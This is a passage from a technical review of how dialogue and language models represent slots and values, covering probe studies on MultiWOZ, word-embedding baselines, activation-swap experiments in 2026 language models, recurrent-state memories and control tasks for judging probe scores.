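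Switching off part of a network can break it in ways that have little to do with memory. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, avoided this problem by giving the model the attention record from one prompt and the recurrent state from another. Each prompt contained a small dictionary and an instruction to answer in a certain language. When asked for a dictionary entry, the model gave the value from the attention record in the language from the recurrent state in at least 99% of cases. Afendulev and colleagues point out that this shows what each memory causes the model to do, not what it contains. They leave probing to future work, whereas Hupkes and colleagues probed the booking model's states without changing them.

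Recurrent layers can also help attention find the right entry. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, gave hybrid models a list of pairs such as "mango=wood" and asked for the value of one key. They copied the output of one block of recurrent layers at the last word of this prompt into a second prompt that asked about a different key. The model then answered the first prompt's question 97–99% of the time, although the second prompt's text had not changed. The recurrent layers held the requested key, and attention used it to fetch the value. The decoder's state plays a similar part in the booking model, because it must differ between the cuisine and the location for attention to pick the right word.

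This division of labour isn't universal. Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, studied questions that take two steps, such as finding a ball that belongs to Alice when Alice is in the garden. In some hybrids, writing a different location for Alice into the memory of the recurrent layers after the last attention layer multiplied the odds of the new location by 1.3 to 2.7, so those layers were looking up a fact in their own recurrent memory. Three of the seven hybrids tested showed no such effect, and neither architecture nor training accounted for the difference.

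## Probes of slots and values in MultiWOZ dialogue models (2020–2021)

Dialogue models trained only to write the next reply still learn a fair amount about which slots the user has filled, but much less about the values. Parthasarathi, Pineau and Chandar (2021), in *Do Encoder Representations of Generative Dialogue Models Encode Sufficient Information*, found this in recurrent networks trained on MultiWOZ, a collection of written conversations about hotels, restaurants, taxis and other services. They also probed the same networks before training, with random weights, a check that Hupkes and colleagues had not run on the booking model. These untrained networks did surprisingly well, so only part of each trained network's score reflects learning.

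### Five models and sixteen probes

All five models are encoder-decoders, like the booking model. The plain version has an LSTM encoder with two layers of 256 units, and its decoder starts from the encoder's final state. The second adds attention. The third has another LSTM that processes the words in reverse order, and the fourth, HRED, uses one LSTM for sentences and another for the whole conversation. The fifth is a transformer, which has no recurrent state and relates words to one another through attention.

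Each model received the last 100 words of a dialogue and learned to predict the next utterance. The models trained on about 8,400 dialogues and never received slot labels. Parthasarathi and colleagues then froze the encoders and trained probes for 16 properties of the dialogue. They wanted an alternative to judging models by their replies, because volunteers who compared replies from two runs of the same model called them a tie only about 35% of the time.

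Four of the probes concern slots and values. Suppose a user has asked for a cheap hotel and now wants a Thai restaurant in the north. The "all slots" probe should predict hotel price, restaurant food and restaurant area, out of 37 slots, and the "all values" probe should predict cheap, Thai and north, out of 1,060 values. The "recent slots" and "recent values" probes cover only what the user has just added.

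Several answers can be right at once, so the score is micro-averaged F1. To compute it, one adds up the correct answers a probe gives over all the test dialogues (TP), the wrong answers it gives (FP) and the answers it misses (FN). Then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

Suppose the probe outputs restaurant food, restaurant area and hotel parking for this user. Two answers are right, one is wrong, and the hotel price is missing. For a second user, who has given only a taxi destination, the probe outputs nothing, so it misses one more slot. The totals are TP = 2, FP = 1 and FN = 2, so F1 is 4/7, or 57 on a scale of 0 to 100. F1 does not count the 33 empty slots that the probe correctly leaves out for the first user.

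F1 can miss partial information. A probe of this kind normally considers each value separately and outputs it only if its probability is at least 50%. If the probe gives Thai 40% and every other food 1%, it outputs nothing, and the score is the same as if the state contained no information about the food.

### Slots are easier to read than values

According to the 2021 paper, the probe was logistic regression, which is linear. But its MultiWOZ scores match the ones that an earlier version of the study, by Parthasarathi, Pineau and Chandar (2020), *How To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, lists for a small neural network. The earlier version gives different scores for logistic regression. Here are both sets for the plain LSTM:

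| Task | Neural probe, untrained | Neural probe, trained | Logistic regression, untrained | Logistic regression, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All slots | 29.5 | 51.6 | 10.7 | 52.3 |
| All values | 13.3 | 19.5 | 3.2 | 13.5 |
| Recent slots | 39.7 | 66.0 | 30.5 | 65.9 |
| Recent values | 32.0 | 41.9 | 25.0 | 39.5 |

With the neural probe, training added 22 points for all slots and 26 for recent slots, but only 6 and 10 for their values. The current topic, such as hotels or taxis, was even easier to predict. It has only eight options, and its score rose from 35.9 to 87.6.

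The difference between slots and values makes sense given what the models had to learn. The system should ask "What price range would you like?" when the price slot is empty, almost regardless of whether the food is Thai or Italian. The booking model without attention also managed the conversation perfectly but got almost every call wrong. A similar gap appears in far larger language models from 2026.

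With the neural probe, the untrained, randomly initialized LSTM scored 57% to 76% as high as the trained one on each of the four tasks. On some other tasks, training made almost no difference. When the probe had to identify which information the user had repeated, it scored 64.8 on the untrained model and 66.1 on the trained one, so a score in the sixties can mean very little without the untrained baseline.

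Logistic regression reads slots from the trained LSTM as well as the neural probe does, but gets only 10.7 for all slots from the random one. Training may therefore have rearranged slot information into a linear form, as well as adding to it. Alternatively, it may simply have enlarged the differences between states that encode the slots. Scikit-learn, the library Parthasarathi and colleagues used, penalises large weights in logistic regression by default, and a probe needs large weights to read small differences. Their plots show the states of most of the recurrent encoders spreading out during training, which would make the same differences easier to read. Rescaling all the states to the same spread before fitting the probes would separate the two explanations.

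The LSTM with attention scored almost the same as the plain LSTM, with 51.5 for all slots and 19.3 for all values. Adding attention in MultiWOZ did not make the encoder lose more information. In the booking model, by contrast, the encoder quickly lost the user's values, perhaps because the decoder could retrieve them through attention. The booking model's calls depended on attention, whereas the MultiWOZ replies did not improve with it. If the MultiWOZ decoder made little use of attention, adding it would not be expected to change the encoder.

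### How a random network keeps its input

A network with random weights can preserve what it receives because it still mixes each new word into its state. A recurrent network without gates or squashing shows this most clearly. Its update is

h_t = W h_(t−1) + U x_t,

where W and U are random matrices and x_t is the vector for the current word. Applying the rule repeatedly gives

h_t = U x_t + W U x_(t−1) + W² U x_(t−2) + ...

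The sum still includes every earlier word, multiplied by a matrix that depends on how long ago the word came. "Thai" three words ago and "Thai" ten words ago therefore contribute vectors that point in different directions. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, random directions are nearly perpendicular, so a probe can pick out one word's contribution with little interference from the others.

The signal from older words usually fades. If each multiplication by W shrinks a vector by 10%, a word from ten steps ago keeps 35% of its original size and one from fifty steps ago keeps 0.5%. The random LSTM scores 32.0 on recent values and 13.3 on all values, which fits this pattern.

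Engineers have long used recurrent networks with fixed random weights, called echo state networks, in which only the readout is trained. In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) built random sentence encoders on top of pretrained word vectors. Over ten tasks, the best random encoder averaged 1.7 points below InferSent, which was trained on labelled sentence pairs, and 0.4 points above SkipThought, which took about a month to train. They conclude that most of the power of such systems comes from good word vectors.

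An untrained network's hidden states may even preserve the input words more exactly than a trained network's. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) trained probes to identify a neighbouring word from an LSTM's hidden state, and the untrained LSTM beat every trained one. On part-of-speech tagging, it was only 3 points behind the best trained model. But when they cut the probe's training data to 1%, the untrained LSTM did worse at tagging than all the trained models, and worse than giving each word its most common tag. They think that a probe with plenty of data can identify the neighbouring words from the hidden state and memorise which tags go with them.

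A slot probe could likewise learn that "cheap" near "hotel" means the hotel price slot, in which case the encoder would only have to preserve the two words. Repeating the MultiWOZ probes with 1% of the dialogues would show how much of the trained LSTM's advantage comes from organising the information so that a probe can learn from a few examples. *Analyzing analytical methods* (2020), a study of speech models, also uses random networks to identify what training changes.

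### The transformer's falling scores

Training had the opposite effect on the transformer. These are its scores with the neural probe:

| Task | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| All slots | 62.9 | 21.3 |
| All values | 39.6 | 5.1 |
| Recent slots | 45.6 | 26.2 |
| Recent values | 30.6 | 22.1 |

With logistic regression, the transformer's score for all values fell from 46.6 to 9.5, so the fall does not depend on the choice of probe. Yet its replies were closer to the human ones, with a BLEU score (a measure of overlap in words and short phrases) of 29.4, against 15.8 for the plain LSTM. Parthasarathi and colleagues infer that recurrent networks "might preserve task information better than the Transformers".

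The untrained transformer had higher scores for all slots and all values than any trained recurrent encoder, the best of which reached 56.0 and 20.0. This casts doubt on the paper's suggestion that the probes measure understanding of the conversation, since the model with the best scores had not been trained.

Much of this comes from how the researchers summarised each model's states. A transformer produces one state per word, and the probe received their average. With random weights, this average is close to an unordered list of the words in the dialogue, so a word from 90 words ago counts as much as the latest one. An LSTM's final state, however, favours recent words. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) supports this account, as it found that probes on random transformers relied mostly on which words were present and hardly at all on their order. The untrained transformer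 (30.6) and the untrained LSTM (32.0) scored about the same on recent values, where a long memory doesn't help.

This unordered list is also a useful yardstick for the gap between slots and values. MultiWOZ has so many values that a probe gets few examples of most of them, which would lower the value scores whatever the encoder did. In the untrained transformer, the score for all values is 63% of the score for all slots, but in the trained LSTM it is only 38%. For recent information the two figures are 67% and 63%. So the small number of examples may explain most of the gap for what the user has just said, but the LSTM does seem to lose older values faster than older slots. (Logistic regression gives the LSTM an extra gap for recent values too, though a smaller one than for older values.)

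Parthasarathi and colleagues averaged the transformer's states both before and after training, so averaging cannot explain the fall in its probe performance. But averaging weakens the comparison with the LSTM. The plain LSTM's decoder receives only the final state, so training pushes that state to hold whatever the reply needs. The transformer's decoder can attend to each word's state separately, so its training doesn't require the average to be informative. A value may still be readable from the state of the word that mentions it. A probe with its own attention over the separate states could test this.

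The transformer was also larger, with 41 million parameters against 11 or 12 million for the recurrent models, and 8,400 dialogues is very little data for a transformer. Parthasarathi and colleagues expect transformers to do better with more data. They also used a learning rate of .004 for all five models, whereas another group that probed small dialogue models in 2020 trained its transformers at .001 and raised the rate gradually at the start. A rate that suits an LSTM may have damaged the transformer's states, although the transformer's high BLEU score shows that training did not fail outright.

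Not all the recurrent encoders did well. HRED's score for recent values fell from 31.7 to 21.3, slightly below the trained transformer's, and its results on several tasks varied widely between runs. The safest conclusion is that small LSTMs of that time, trained on a few thousand dialogues, kept slot information in a form that was easier to read than the average state of one small transformer.

### Plain word embeddings as a baseline

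*Probing Neural Dialog Models for Conversational Understanding* (Saleh, Deutsch and colleagues, 2020) used a stricter baseline than a random network. It compared the encoder's states with the average of the word embeddings, which are the vectors a model uses for words before it takes context into account. If a probe does as well with the averaged embeddings as with the encoder's states, the encoder has added nothing that the probe can use. The embeddings had a higher average score than the encoder states in all the small models tested.

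Saleh and colleagues tested an LSTM, an LSTM with attention and a transformer, each in two sizes. The small models had about 14 million parameters and were trained from scratch on DailyDialog, a set of everyday conversations from a website for English learners. The large ones had about 70 million and were first trained on Wikipedia articles. The probe was a small neural network. For the word embeddings, they gave the probe two averages, one over the current utterance and one over all earlier utterances, which preserves a little of the order.

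The eight tasks were to identify:

- the kind of answer a question calls for
- whether two utterances agree, contradict each other or are unrelated
- what the user is doing in a MultiWOZ turn, such as giving details about a hotel
- the user's current goal in SGD, another collection of task dialogues, such as finding a restaurant
- the goal of a single command
- the person or thing a pronoun refers to
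- the speaker's sentiment
- the topic of a DailyDialog conversation

None of these probes predicts a slot value. The MultiWOZ label indicates that the user has mentioned a hotel, but not that the user wants a cheap one.

| Model | Word embeddings, average accuracy | Encoder state, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Small LSTM | 70.5 | 64.4 |
| Small LSTM with attention | 69.7 | 67.8 |
| Small transformer | 74.7 | 60.7 |
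| Large LSTM | 73.8 | 73.6 |
| Large LSTM with attention | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| Large transformer | 74.3 | 65.0 |

The paper prints 65.7 and 60.2 for the small LSTM, but the model's eight individual scores average 70.5 and 64.4. Always choosing the most common answer would score 27.5. Pretrained GloVe embeddings, which don't come from a dialogue model, scored 74.2 with the small models' vocabulary.

For the small LSTM, probing the encoder state instead of the embeddings lowered accuracy most on the two tasks closest to belief tracking, from 88.1% to 69.7% on MultiWOZ and from 63.2% to 47.3% on SGD. Accuracy on question types and topics was slightly higher from the state. For the large LSTM, accuracy on SGD was higher from the state (72.9%, against 69.8% from the embeddings), which is encouraging because the user's goal in SGD often depends on several turns.

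Saleh and colleagues suggest that an encoder may emphasise information needed for the next reply and lose or obscure the rest. Their models were also trained on everyday conversations from DailyDialog, while most of the probing data came from other sources. Only the topic task used DailyDialog, and there every model beat GloVe when the probe received both the state and the embeddings. Parthasarathi and colleagues trained and tested their LSTMs on the same collection, which gave those models an advantage.

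The small transformer's 14-point loss resembles the falling scores in MultiWOZ, and here the embeddings and the states were averaged in the same way. But a later experiment did not reproduce the loss. In *Multi-Source Probing for Open-Domain Conversational Understanding*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023) also trained a small transformer from scratch on DailyDialog and probed it with a small neural network. On the MultiWOZ task they got 91.3% from the encoder states and 92.1% from the embeddings, whereas Saleh and colleagues got 68.7% and 90.9%. Small transformers can evidently keep this information, and whether they do probably depends on details of training.

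Li and colleagues found that the states of BlenderBot, a dialogue model pretrained on 1.5 billion Reddit comment threads, did better than the embeddings on all seven tasks they used. With a stronger probe, which retrains the model's decoder, the states of the small transformer also did better, though the margins were small. A probe that powerful can learn much of the task itself instead of relying on information already in the states, a problem that researchers try to measure with control tasks.

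When Li and colleagues replaced the small transformer's embeddings with random vectors, the simple probe still scored 87.2%. Recognising words such as "hotel" and "book" is apparently enough for most MultiWOZ turns.

When a user changes their mind, a model needs to know which value came last as well as which values were mentioned. If someone asks for Thai food, switches to Italian and then talks about the area, the average embedding of the earlier turns contains both foods but not their order. An encoder that tracks the conversation should clearly beat the embeddings on such turns, but neither Parthasarathi and colleagues nor Saleh and colleagues score them separately. There is some reason to doubt that it would, because Saleh and colleagues' encoders had learned very little from the order of the turns. Shuffling the utterances in the training conversations changed average probing accuracy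 by no more than about two points.

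## Language models that keep no explicit belief state (2026)

A current language model can search for a restaurant without a belief tracker. It writes the database query directly from the conversation so far, so no component lists the user's slot values first. *Lost with a Map*, by Dokme and Heck, looks for those values inside eight such models. Just before a model writes its query, a linear probe can usually identify which slots the user has set, but it rarely recovers their values. The values are still easy to read at the words where the user stated them, and the models depend on those words when they write the query.

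### A vector for every word

Most large language models are transformers, which keep a vector for each word at every layer and use attention to draw on the vectors of earlier words. Later words cannot change these vectors, so if a user asks for Thai food and later switches to Italian, the vectors at "Thai" stay the same. A recurrent tracker has only one state, so it must revise that state to record the switch.

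This ordering limits what a probe can find at a given word. If a user says "for the food, I'd like Thai", the vector at "food" cannot contain Thai, because the user hasn't said it yet. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) points out that the vector may instead contain a kind of address that the model later associates with Thai. So even if a probe fails to find the value at "food", the model may still use that word when it retrieves the value.

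Early probes of language models compressed each utterance into one vector, which hides where a value is. *Probing Task-Oriented Dialogue Representation from Language Models* (Wu and Xiong, 2020) tested 12 models, including BERT and GPT-2, on MultiWOZ. It used the vector of a special first token for BERT and its relatives, and the average over all words for GPT-2 and its relatives. A one-layer probe for which of 18 slots a system reply mentioned had an F1 below .30 for every model. Most models scored above .75 when the probe was for what the system was doing, such as recommending or booking.

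Wu and Xiong concluded that the models contain less information about slots than about intents and actions. However, their slot probe used the system's replies, and users supply most slot information. When they grouped utterances by similarity instead of training a probe, the groups matched the slot labels better for user utterances than for system replies.

### Slots before the query, values at their mentions

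*Lost with a Map* studies eight open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and OLMo families, with between 7 and 72 billion parameters. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so much stronger ones now exist. Each model receives up to 64 lines of dialogue and an instruction to write a one-line query, such as "domain: restaurant; area: north; food: thai". Dokme and Heck trained linear probes on vectors from the last position before the query, which they call the decision site, at a layer about 70% of the way through the model. They trained the MultiWOZ probes on 8,432 dialogues and tested them on 999 others.

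| What the probe predicts | Where it reads | Score across the eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Topic, such as hotels | Decision site | F1 .926–.976 |
| Slots the user has set | Decision site | F1 .752–.808 |
| Information the user has requested | Decision site | F1 .662–.802 |
| Exact value | Words that stated it | Accuracy .961–.993 |
| Exact value | Decision site | Accuracy .182–.313 |
| Exact value | Just after the slot's name | Accuracy .618–.942 |

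The three rows for exact values use the same 3,255 examples, in which the user had stated the value exactly three turns earlier. High accuracy at the words stating the value is expected, since a probe at "Thai" only has to recognise the word. The drop at the decision site is more informative, because a transformer's design allows it to collect the current values there.

For the last row, Dokme and Heck added the start of a query, such as "domain: restaurant; food:", and trained a new probe at its final position, where the value was much easier to read. So the models seem to retrieve a value just before writing it, much as the booking model of Hupkes and colleagues did through attention while writing its calls. The effect depends on the kind of slot. In the smallest Qwen model, the probe scored .82 to .98 on slots with a short list of options, but still only .03 to .36 on names, times and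 the numbers in bookings. A model may copy a restaurant's name piece by piece from the earlier text, so that no single vector needs to contain the whole name.

Language models handle stories about objects in boxes in a similar way. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports that the final position does not consistently encode the contents of all the boxes, and that the models gather the contents of one box only after the question names it. The paper also shows that accuracy can mislead when most answers are "absent". One probe on a Code Llama model was right 88% of the time, but it found only 29% of the objects that were present, and only 13% of the objects it reported were there.

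If the hidden state at the final position lacks a slot value, a transformer can still retrieve it from an earlier position, but the plain LSTM that Parthasarathi and colleagues probed could not.

### After the user changes a value

If a probe can read both "Thai" and "Italian" at the positions where they were mentioned, the model must still determine which one applies. Dokme and Heck tested this first on 304 value changes in SGD dialogues. At each position, the probe chose between the old and new values, so chance accuracy was .5. It identified the old value at its own mention with an accuracy of .868 to .898 and the new value at its mention with .885 to .941. At the decision site, it identified the value that currently applied with an accuracy of only .477 to .576.

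They repeated the test on 960 artificial dialogues, built in pairs. Both dialogues in a pair contain the same two values, and only a final cue determines which value is current. The probe scored .510 to .591. Small neural networks, used as more flexible probes, did no better on the four models where the researchers tried them, scoring .494 to .559.

The models themselves often did better than the probe. Llama-70B chose the current value in 84% of the dialogues and got both members right in 72% of pairs. It was also right in 82% of the cases where its probe was wrong, so it must have information about which value is current. It may hold that information in a different form or at different positions than the probe reads, or it may work out the answer only as it writes.

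The smallest Qwen model did much worse, with 43% of dialogues and 2.7% of pairs correct. It therefore got exactly one member right in about 81% of the pairs, as a model would if it usually gave the same answer whatever the final cue. The probe may have failed on this model simply because the model itself failed to work out the current value.

In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) identify a group of attention heads that links an entity to its new attribute after a change. Attention heads carry information between positions, so if dialogue models use similar heads to decide between Thai and Italian, a probe on one vector could easily miss the process.

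### Changing the stated value inside the model

A probe at "Thai" would succeed even if the model never used that word in later computation. Dokme and Heck therefore interfered with the stated values while the models ran. In the first experiment, they prevented every later position from attending to the words that gave a value. They chose values that the user had stated at least three turns earlier and that the system had not repeated since.

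Blocking the stated words cut the accuracy of the values the models produced from between .473 and .605 to between .202 and .239. Blocking other spans of the same length changed accuracy by less than .01. The slot probe's output at the decision site stayed the same in at least 98% of cases. So the models need the stated words to produce the value, but at the decision site, the information about which slots are active no longer depends much on those words. Because the block affects all later positions, the experiment doesn't show whether the value reaches the decision site directly from "Thai" or through words in between.

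The second experiment makes the kind of swap that nobody tried on the booking model. Dokme and Heck took two dialogues that were identical except for one value, such as Thai in one and Indian in the other. At an early layer, they replaced the vectors at "Thai" with the vectors from "Indian" and left the visible text unchanged. They then measured

log P(Indian) − log P(Thai).

This quantity was negative in every model before the swap and positive afterwards. The average change ranged from 6.55 to 14.22 across the models. If the logarithms are natural, even the smallest of these changes multiplies the odds of Indian against Thai by about 700. The models wrote the substituted value in 58% to 67% of cases after the swap, compared with 9% to 12% before it.

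In three controls, the researchers inserted a random vector of the same size, the vector for an unrelated slot's value, or the right vector at the wrong words. None of these reversed the preference, which shows that the vector's content and location both matter. The swap itself also changed the values of 6% to 9% of the other active slots.

For the third experiment, they wrote 214 pairs of dialogues in which a user asks for one value, such as a cheap restaurant, and then changes it to expensive. In one version, the user then confirms the change, which makes "cheap" out of date. In the other, the user tells the system to ignore the change and keep the first price range, so "cheap" is still current. The word is in the same place in both versions. Hiding it lowered log P(cheap) − log P(expensive) by 14.66 on average when cheap was current and by 6.31 when it was out of date. Hiding a random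 span of the same length had almost no effect.

A drop of 6.31 still divides the odds of "cheap" by about 550, so a withdrawn value continues to influence the model. The influence was weaker after withdrawal in all eight models. Dokme and Heck also report that hiding the word "cheap" turns more correct choices into wrong ones when cheap is the current value. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because hiding the word pushes a model towards "expensive", which is the right answer once the user has withdrawn cheap.

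Old values can also cause errors. In simulated conversations, the smallest Qwen model searched for an outdated value after 29 of 753 changes, and Llama-8B did so after 121 of 884. Hiding the outdated mention corrected 17 of Qwen's errors and 47 of Llama's, while hiding random spans corrected 3 and 8. Of the 692 decisions that Qwen had got right after a change, hiding the outdated value made only two wrong, while hiding the current value made 624 wrong.

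Probes could not have shown any of this, since they find the old value at its mention whether or not it causes an error. They also could not have shown that the effect lasts. At the turn where the user changed a value, every model depended more on the new mention than on the old one. Four turns later, four of the models depended more on the old mention, and the other four showed no clear difference. (Later repetitions of either value remained visible, so this does not mean that the models went back to the old value.)

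The interventions alter the stated values but not the slot information at the decision site. That information is decodable, and a model could plausibly use it to select which slots to write, but these experiments don't test whether it does.

### Correcting queries with the slot probe

A readout can be useful even if the model itself does not use that information. Dokme and Heck built a controller that compares the slot probe's output with the query the model has just written. The probe estimates the probability that the user has set each slot. The controller tries to add a missing slot to the query if its probability is above .7, and proposes to delete a slot from the query if its probability is below .5.

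Suppose a user has asked for a cheap Italian restaurant, and the model writes a query that specifies only the food. The probe gives the price slot a score of .9, so the controller searches the user's turns for a price, finds "cheap" and adds it to the query. The controller always takes the latest value the user explicitly stated. It cancels a deletion if the user's words still support the slot, and it rejects values the database doesn't contain.

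Five of the models each attempted 1,000 simulated tasks. A query is exact if it matches the reference query, and a task is successful if the whole conversation met the user's goal.

| Method | Exact queries | Task success | Correct queries spoiled per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | .318 | .272 | 0 |
| Same model writes out a belief state first, with ten examples | .393 | .363 | .768 |
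| Separately trained tracker | .549 | .372 | .650 |
| Controller with slot probe | .621 | .371 | .074 |
| Query built from the correct belief state | .983 | .423 | not applicable |

The trained tracker is T5-small, a model with 60.5 million parameters that writes out every slot and value. It learned from the same 22,083 decision points as the controller's probe, which has at most about 51,000 parameters. The tracker and the controller were equally good at completing tasks on average, but the tracker succeeded more often with OLMo-7B (.426 against .376) and the controller did with OLMo-32B (.640 against .584). The tracker replaced the whole query each time, so it spoiled correct queries about nine times as often as the controller did. A larger tracker might have done better.

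Task success rose much less than query accuracy. Even with queries built from the correct belief state, success reached only .423, so most of the remaining failures must have other causes, such as what the model says to the user after the search.

Some of the controller's benefit does not depend on hidden states. Removing values that the database does not recognise and slots that don't belong in the query raised the share of exact queries from .318 to .445, about two fifths of the controller's gain. The probe accounts for much of the rest. When the researchers shuffled its outputs between conversations about the same topic, .586 of the smallest Qwen model's logged queries were correct, compared with .708 with the unshuffled outputs and .518 without the controller.

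The controller reads slots from the hidden state, which identifies them reliably, but takes values from the text. A value probe at the decision site would be wrong at least two thirds of the time, and a probe for the current value would be right only slightly more than half the time. The transcript contains the exact words, and a simple rule can pick the latest ones.

The rule fails when the user never says the value. In 4,490 turns of human-written dialogue, the user's words contained no evidence for 21% of the correct values, often because the system had suggested a restaurant and the user replied with something like "book it". The share of exact queries still rose from .168 to .326 on these dialogues, but most queries remained wrong.

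The controller's success also depended on the type of error. Dokme and Heck sorted the constraints that the models had left out of their queries. The controller restored 83% of the missing constraints when the slot probe was confident and the model, given the slot's name, did not favour a wrong value. It restored only 13% when the model favoured a wrong value, mostly because the user's turns contained no usable value. It could not restore any when the probe indicated that the user had not set the slot.

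### Language models with a recurrent state

A recurrent tracker keeps no separate vector for "Thai" that it can consult later in the call. Researchers therefore cannot block attention to the word, and would have to change the state itself or remove the word from the input and rerun the tracker. The controller's division of labour is easier to adapt, since a probe on the recurrent state could identify the active slots and a rule could look up their values in a stored transcript.

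Several newer language models have recurrent layers, some without any attention, and their memories show what a single state must do when a user changes their mind. In linear attention, the memory is a table of numbers S. According to *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026), each word adds a product of two vectors, a key k and a value v:

S_t = S_(t−1) + k_t v_tᵀ.

The layer reads the table by multiplying it by a query vector. The table is close to the sum of bound pairs that Zhang and McCoy propose, with the key as the role and v as the filler. Suppose the model stores both Thai and Italian under the same food key of length 1. Reading with that key returns Thai + Italian, which weights both foods equally and doesn't show which came last.

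Another design, DeltaNet, removes part of the old entry before adding the new one. With a strength β between 0 and 1, reading the food key after the change gives

(1 − β) Thai + β Italian.

If β is .8, the result is mostly Italian with a trace of Thai, much like the Hybrid tracker's belief table. If β is 1, Thai is gone. *Integral DeltaNet* (2026) notes that a model cannot recover from its recurrent state what overwriting or decay has removed, even if the information becomes important again. This is a problem when a user says "ignore that last change and keep my first choice". Real models learn their own keys and may store the two foods under different keys, which would preserve both.

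The closest thing to a slot-value probe on a modern recurrent model uses a phone book. Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, gave Mamba-2 models a name, then a long list of names and numbers, and asked for the number that belonged to the name. Because the name comes first, the model could in principle store one number and ignore the rest. Belief tracking is similar, since the slots are known before the call begins. Mamba's update is

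h_t = exp(Δ_t A) h_(t−1) + Δ_t B_t x_t,

where the model computes Δ_t, a gate, from the current word's vector x_t. A is negative, so a large gate erases much of the old state and writes the new word strongly. With A at −1, a gate of .1 keeps 90% of the old state and a gate of 3 keeps 5%.

Putting the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled one 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on long phone books. To find out why, Yarden and colleagues replaced the numbers with 20 professions and trained linear probes on the recurrent state after the entry had passed. When the entry had the extra word, the right profession was easier to read and became readable in earlier layers. The state in each layer has over a million numbers, compared with LecTrack's 100 cells, so a linear probe for 20 professions needs about 21 million weights. A probe that large can fit a lot of noise, but this affects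 both versions of the list equally, so comparing them is still informative.

Yarden and colleagues then copied the gate values at the ten digits of the right number from the marked list into the unmarked one, which raised accuracy almost to the marked level. Copying them in the other direction lowered accuracy. Enlarging the gates at those digits made accuracy nearly perfect. The state therefore had enough room for the number, but the model often failed to write it strongly enough. Without the extra word, the model took nearly ten layers to identify the relevant entry, and its gates responded only several layers later. By then, some of the layers that should have stored the number had already processed it.

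A recurrent state can also hold information that the model's ordinary word vectors do not show. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) adapts a method for reading concepts from transformers to the recurrent states of Mamba models. For every Mamba model, reading from both the recurrent states and the word vectors worked better than reading from the word vectors alone on at least five of six groups of tests. LecTrack's cell state can similarly hold extra information, on a small scale.

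Other readouts have done badly. In *Lost in State Space* (2026), a small neural probe on the final state of a 130-million-parameter Mamba model correctly identified the sentiment of 79% of sentences. But when it was used to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, it labelled all 1,043 as grammatical. Neither task requires remembering a particular value, so the result is better evidence that probing these states can fail than evidence about slots.

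In models that combine attention with recurrence, the recurrent part may store the general subject instead of the exact word. Afendulev and colleagues gave such models a passage and then deleted their attention records, leaving only the recurrent state. Exact retrieval failed, as it had for Michalak and Abreu. After a list of words such as "bed", "pillow" and "tired", a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrongly said 87% of the time that "sleep" had been on the list, compared with 10% for unrelated words. A dialogue model with this kind of memory might store that the user wanted Asian food but not that they wanted Thai.

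These models had attention available during training, so their recurrent layers had little need to store exact words. Training also matters in purely recurrent models. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) found that the number of pairs a linear-attention model can retrieve grows roughly in proportion to the size of its state if the model trains directly on retrieval. Ordinary language-model training did not reliably produce this ability. A belief tracker trained on slot labels gets this kind of direct training, so it may keep values in its state that a general-purpose recurrent model of the same size would lose.

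## What a probe's score can and cannot prove

Researchers usually take a high probe score to mean that the hidden state contains a slot value, and a low score to mean that it doesn't. Some also conclude that the model uses whatever the probe finds. Each of these inferences can be wrong, and there are different checks for each. Most of the checks come from studies of grammar rather than dialogue, and a few need to be adapted for slot values.

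### High scores and random labels

Suppose a neural probe recovers the right food from 90% of a tracker's hidden states. The states may represent the food. Or they may only preserve the caller's recent words, and the probe may have learned from its training data which words go with which food.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. A control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. The network was not trained on these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

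Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a recurrent language model, for 45 parts of speech such as noun and verb:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large neural probe was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on the real task and 21.6 points more accurate on the random labels. Its accuracy of 97.3 is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

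Control tasks are harder to design for slot values. Shuffling the names of the foods, so that Thai becomes Italian and Italian becomes French in every dialogue, only renames the probe's outputs. A linear probe with the same weights, but with its rows reordered to match, would score exactly as before, so its selectivity would be zero for any tracker.

Random labels for words cause a different problem when the vocabulary is small. The booking model of Hupkes and colleagues has 500 hidden units, and its training data contain 86 distinct words. If the states after different words point in linearly independent directions, a linear probe can fit any assignment of labels to all 86. It might then score close to 100% on the control task and 31% on cuisine, for a selectivity of about −69. That would only mean that the latest word is easier to read from the state than a value from thirty words earlier.

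*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a similar difficulty. Its probe got 74% of the random labels right, only 20 points below its score on real parts of speech. Judged by selectivity, it would have been the worst probe in the study, although another of the paper's tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation cannot contain random labels. A state that identifies a word also determines that word's label, even if the label is arbitrary.

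In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck used a control that suits slots better. They compressed each language model's hidden states to 32 directions chosen using the correct labels, then tried to recover the topic, the active slots and the user's requests. They repeated this with directions chosen using shuffled labels. The correct labels gave better results for every model and task.

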